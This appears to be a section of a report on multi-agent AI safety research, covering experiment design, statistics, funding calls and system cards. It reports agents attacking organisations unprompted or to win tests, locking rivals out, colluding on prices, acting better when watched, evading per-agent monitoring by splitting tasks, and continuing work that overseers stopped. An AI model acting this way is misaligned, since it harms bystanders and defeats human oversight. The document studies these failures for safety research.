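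Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for proposals from a philanthropic funder, excludes matrix games unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and memory. That is reasonable for a fund with limited money. Matrix games are still useful for screening, since a researcher can try fifty payoff tables in an afternoon and then test the two most interesting in a realistic environment.

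Simulated economies are richer, but their designers have to decide how the customers behave. If customers never leave a shop that refuses refunds, refusing refunds will look profitable no matter what the agents are like.

Live deployments avoid this problem. In the AI Village that Kozobarich followed, for example, agents could email real organisations. Live deployments also provide natural experiments, such as when a developer replaces the model behind many agents but most of their tasks stay the same. A company that counts how often agents undo each other's work could compare the weeks before and after the change, although something else may have changed at the same time.

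Incident analysis has the opposite strengths from a controlled experiment. The Hugging Face breach proved more convincingly than any simulation could have that agents can organise an attack nobody ordered. But incident reports rarely include how many similar runs went well, and they may omit details needed to explain the behaviour. Anderson calls some of his conclusions about the breach somewhat speculative, partly because it was unclear how much alignment training the models had received.

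Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a good explanation of group behaviour. The proposed rules must be able to produce the behaviour, they must identify the process that actually produces it, and evidence from real use must support that process. If a researcher programs agents to attack whoever last changed a file, the agents will fight over a backend, so the rule meets the first condition. It fails the second if agents in real use fight because they misjudge each other's motives.

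### A worked experiment

Anthropic's test with three languages is a good starting point because it reliably produces fights between agents. The test covered several models, but each run used three copies of the same model, each with a different goal. The design below varies four things.

| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | All agents must use the same language | The agents must use three different languages |
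| Communication | No message board | A shared message board |
| Models | All agents run on one model | The agents run on models from three developers |
| Group size | 3 agents | 12 agents |

This gives 16 combinations. With 120 episodes of four hours each, the whole experiment has 1,920 episodes.

To keep the comparisons fair, groups of twelve still compete over at most three languages, since otherwise the larger groups would also have more goals. For each combination with a single model, the researchers run 40 episodes on each of the three models and compare mixed groups with the average of the three. In mixed groups, they assign languages to agents at random.

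The agents share the server with a clinic's simulated appointment system, whose downtime measures the harm to bystanders. The agents can also write to a simulated human, a script that replies after 30 minutes and settles any dispute. Agents without a message board may still leave each other text files, so the researchers should record these.

If agents fight even when they all have to use the same language, the cause is miscoordination. The extra fighting when they have different languages shows the effect of conflicting goals.

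Graders sort each episode into Anthropic's four endings (force, passivity, truce or not settled) and record the first attack, the first message to the human and the longest lockout. The longest lockout matters because some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. The graders should not know which combination they are reading. AI graders should come from a different model family than the agents, and people should check a sample of their grades.

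The most useful result might be whether a message board brings peace in mixed groups as well as among copies. If it works only among copies, the high truce rate in Anthropic's test probably depended on the agents being copies. If it works equally well in both, there is more reason to expect peace between agents from rival developers.

None of the machines should be able to reach the internet. Claude broke into three organisations because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly closed test online. Someone who did not build the network should therefore try to reach the internet from it before the agents start. Isolation makes the test less realistic because the agents can't search the web or pay for anything. Copies of websites and play money can partly make up for this.

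### How many episodes are enough

The sample size should be the number of episodes, not agents, because agents in the same episode influence each other. If half of 120 episodes end by force, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/120), or about 9 percentage points. With twelve agents in each episode, counting every agent separately would give a sample of 1,440 and a margin of 2.6 points. That margin is too small if one lockout decides the outcome for all twelve, because counting the other eleven adds no information about how often lockouts happen.

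Even if the correlation between agents in an episode is only 0.5, the 1,440 agents are worth about 220 independent ones.

The margin is also about 9 points for a combined effect like the one above, although each combination has only 120 episodes. This is because the design reuses every episode in several comparisons. To measure the overall effect of a message board, the researchers can compare the 960 episodes that have one with the 960 that don't, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points on the difference. Comparing just two combinations would give about 13. (All of these margins assume rates near 50%.)

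These calculations cover only chance differences between episodes on the same server with the same backend. Suppose the true rate of fights varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then 120 episodes in one workplace estimate the average over all workplaces with a margin of error of about 31 points. Twelve episodes in each of ten workplaces reduce that margin to about 13 points at roughly the same running cost. A researcher with money for more episodes should usually spend it on more environments.

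Rare disasters are harder to measure. If 300 episodes pass without one, the true rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 10,000 such encounters a day, that rate would mean about 100 disasters a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a disaster.

Starting some episodes in the middle of a conflict can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose lockouts happen in 10% of episodes, and 5% of lockouts end with the permanent loss of the clinic's records. In 300 ordinary episodes, researchers would expect 1.5 such losses. If all 300 start just after a lockout, they would expect 15, and could multiply the rate they find by 10% to estimate the rate in ordinary episodes. This works only if agents placed in a staged lockout behave like agents that reached one on their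 own.

The experiment would cost somewhat under $600,000 to run, which is manageable. The 1,920 episodes add up to 57,600 hours of agent time, and AISI's test runs with GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour. Using cheaper models would reduce the total. Including at least one open-weight model would let others repeat part of the experiment after the closed models are withdrawn.

### What developers test now

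When developers release an advanced model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities and how they tested its safety. Few of these tests involve other agents. As of August 2026, the only ones Anderson had found in any system card were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in the card for Claude Opus 5.

A successful cartel raises an agent's score in the Arena, so readers of the card need to know how the agent earned its money as well as how much it earned.

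Developers know more about how their agents interact than the cards suggest. Anthropic published its three-language experiment as separate research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company also acknowledges that a model may become misaligned only in certain contexts. Anderson thinks the report is generally thoughtful but underestimates the risk that many agents will fail in this way at once.

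A card could include a short standard set of results without revealing much about the model: how often the agent locks out a rival with an incompatible task, how often it asks a human first, and whether it raises prices when it meets other sellers. Each figure should come with the number of episodes and the names of the models the other agents ran on.

A developer can easily test a model against copies of itself, but testing it against the agents it will meet after release is harder because those come from competitors. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers may need to coordinate their safety tests but may hesitate for commercial reasons. They suggest that governments help, for example through AI safety institutes. An institute could run two developers' unreleased models against each other and tell each developer only how its own model behaved.

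They also mention the more basic difficulty that researchers are still working out how multi-agent failures happen. A standard set of tests chosen today would probably miss some important failures, so it would need regular revision as incidents reveal new ones.

### What the research programmes ask for

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations into evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. For evaluation, they want tests of how models cooperate and of dangerous abilities that appear only in groups. They also want open-ended simulations and studies of how well these match real use. Mitigation includes peer incentives, where agents learn to reward or punish each other, and information design, which means choosing what each agent can know. For collaboration, they look to fields that already regulate interacting systems, such as finance. One idea from finance is to let prices move in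 smaller steps, which may weaken the incentive for algorithms to collude.

They also explain why public or charitable money is needed. Companies have good reason to build communication protocols, which make their agents more useful to customers, but less reason to build tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents, because much of the benefit goes to others.

Some of that money is now available. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists the other partners as Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, with support from Google.org. Projects last one or two years and can apply in one of two tiers, up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million. If every project received $1 million,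 the fund would pay for ten. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and decisions are due in the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, divides the research into four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and oversight of whole groups. It considers the lack of good test environments the first bottleneck, because without them researchers can hardly compare their results in the other three areas. An environment should handle a realistic number of agents, reproduce the behaviour of the best current models, contain dangerous behaviour safely and let others repeat the work. Its designers should also be able to state the real conditions under which its results apply. The worked experiment above would do fairly well on safety and repeatability but badly on size, because it has twelve agents and Schmidt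 Sciences has millions in mind.

The call covers most of the six questions, but none of its examples is about which kinds of agent become more common over time. Applicants could still propose to study this, since the examples are only guidance. Hammond and colleagues list simulating selection pressures as a research direction. The topic is easy to neglect because studying it takes longer and requires a realistic model of how customers choose.

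Schmidt Sciences also excludes solutions that rely on one principal controlling all the agents. This makes sense for a fund concerned with rival owners, but it leaves out conflicts like the one in Anthropic's test when they happen inside a single company. Companies have their own reasons to prevent such conflicts and may do so without a grant.

Other programmes cover part of the subject. Schmidt Sciences has a separate programme on trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million, and one of its three aims includes multi-agent risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that AISI's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 projects. That is well over twice the size of the multi-agent fund, but it is for alignment research in general.

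Doctoral students have much less funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open for applications until 20 December 2026, provides $7,000 a year for computing and conferences but does not cover tuition or living costs. At $10 an hour per agent, the full amount would pay for 58 four-hour episodes with three agents, or about half of one combination in the worked experiment. Students will therefore mostly have to use cheap models, matrix games or environments that others have built, which is another reason to fund shared environments.

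### Would aligning each agent be enough?

Some people doubt that multi-agent research deserves much funding, because there would be far less to worry about if every agent were honest, obeyed the law and stopped when told to. Many of the incidents of 2026 involved agents doing things that a well-aligned agent would not have done even when acting alone. A researcher who solved the problem of aligning individual agents would have done more good than one who measured truces between them.

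A group of agents can behave badly even if each agent behaves well. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that are corrigible individually can be incorrigible together. For example, suppose ten agents each stop as soon as a person tells them to, but also take over any work another agent leaves unfinished. If people stop and inspect them one at a time, the other agents will keep the job going.

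Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that watching each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

These results show that groups can be worse than their members, but not how often this happens. Researchers could find out by ranking twenty models by how they do on single-agent safety tests, then ranking them again by how much damage groups of them do. If the two rankings nearly agree, developers can rely mostly on the cheaper single-agent tests. Anthropic's experience suggests the rankings might not agree, because its models' ability to make peace did not simply improve with their other abilities.

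Some multi-agent remedies will work only after research on single-agent alignment has made progress, because an agreement between two owners does little good if their agents ignore instructions. This is a reason to fund both kinds of research, with more money for single-agent alignment.

### Do results from simulations carry over?

A simulation may leave out what matters most in the real world. Groups of agents can be chaotic, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the situations the agents could meet, whatever the budget.

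A simulation that finds no danger is especially hard to interpret. A short warning stopped nearly all of the self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues planted among coding agents. Anderson suggests this result may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating the ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm. The Hugging Face attackers' false belief about the scorer was one such idea.

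The best test of a simulation is a prediction made in advance. Suppose a company is about to let agents from a second developer into its codebase. Researchers could simulate the change, publish how many lockouts they expect per thousand working days, and compare this with the company's records six months later. If they predict 5 and the company records 50, the simulation is wrong about the rate. It might still correctly predict that a message board prevents more lockouts than a stricter prompt, which may be all the company needs to know. Researchers should therefore predict the effects of remedies as well as the rate of lockouts.

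The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* suggests making large simulations affordable by using smaller models trained to imitate the best ones. Researchers would need to check how closely the smaller models match the originals. A small model that imitated Mythos 5 well in conversation might still fail the hidden-profile tasks, as groups of the other Claude models usually did. A simulation with a thousand of these small models would then mispredict how a thousand copies of Mythos 5 would behave, and researchers wouldn't notice the error because they wouldn't have run Mythos 5 at that scale.

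### Agents that notice the test

Current models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they think someone is watching. This is a bigger problem in larger groups, because any agent that notices the test can tell the others. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of noticing, at least one will notice in 14% of groups of three and in 46% of groups of twelve. Larger groups might therefore seem more peaceful in an experiment only because they are more likely to find out that they are being tested.

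Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by planting a clue, such as an obviously artificial server name, in a random half of the episodes and comparing behaviour with the other half. They could also have a separate model sort transcripts into tests and real work. If it does no better than chance, the agents probably could not tell the difference either, although an agent may notice something that does not appear in the transcript.

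Agents that notice they are being tested do not always behave better. The OpenAI agents attacked a real company to do well on a test. Researchers therefore can't assume that the true rate of harm is higher than the measured rate. It may be lower if the agents treat the test as a game in which anything is allowed.

### Better cooperation can help cartels

Research on how agents make peace could also help them collude. An agent that understands what a rival wants can propose a truce over a server, but it can also propose that they both charge a minimum price for drinks. Anderson thinks it is difficult for developers to build agents that coordinate well without secretly colluding and resist exploitation without starting fights. Schmidt Sciences partly avoids the problem by refusing to fund work that mainly makes agents better at cooperating and has no clear safety purpose.

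Some cooperative skills are less useful to a cartel than others. Sellers who fix prices gain nothing from asking a human for help, and they want to hide their agreement from customers. Research on when agents ask for help, or on agreements that outsiders can inspect, is therefore less risky than research on private bargaining. The risk also depends on what researchers publish. A method for detecting secret messages helps regulators, but a detailed description of messages that escaped detection may help the agents more than the regulators, especially if it ends up in the agents' training data.

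Customers pay for agents that can work together, so developers will train agents to do this even if research on cooperation stops. Stopping the research would mostly leave people less able to notice when agents cooperate against them. A developer that trains its agents to settle disputes could test the same agents in a simulated market before release and check whether customers end up paying more.
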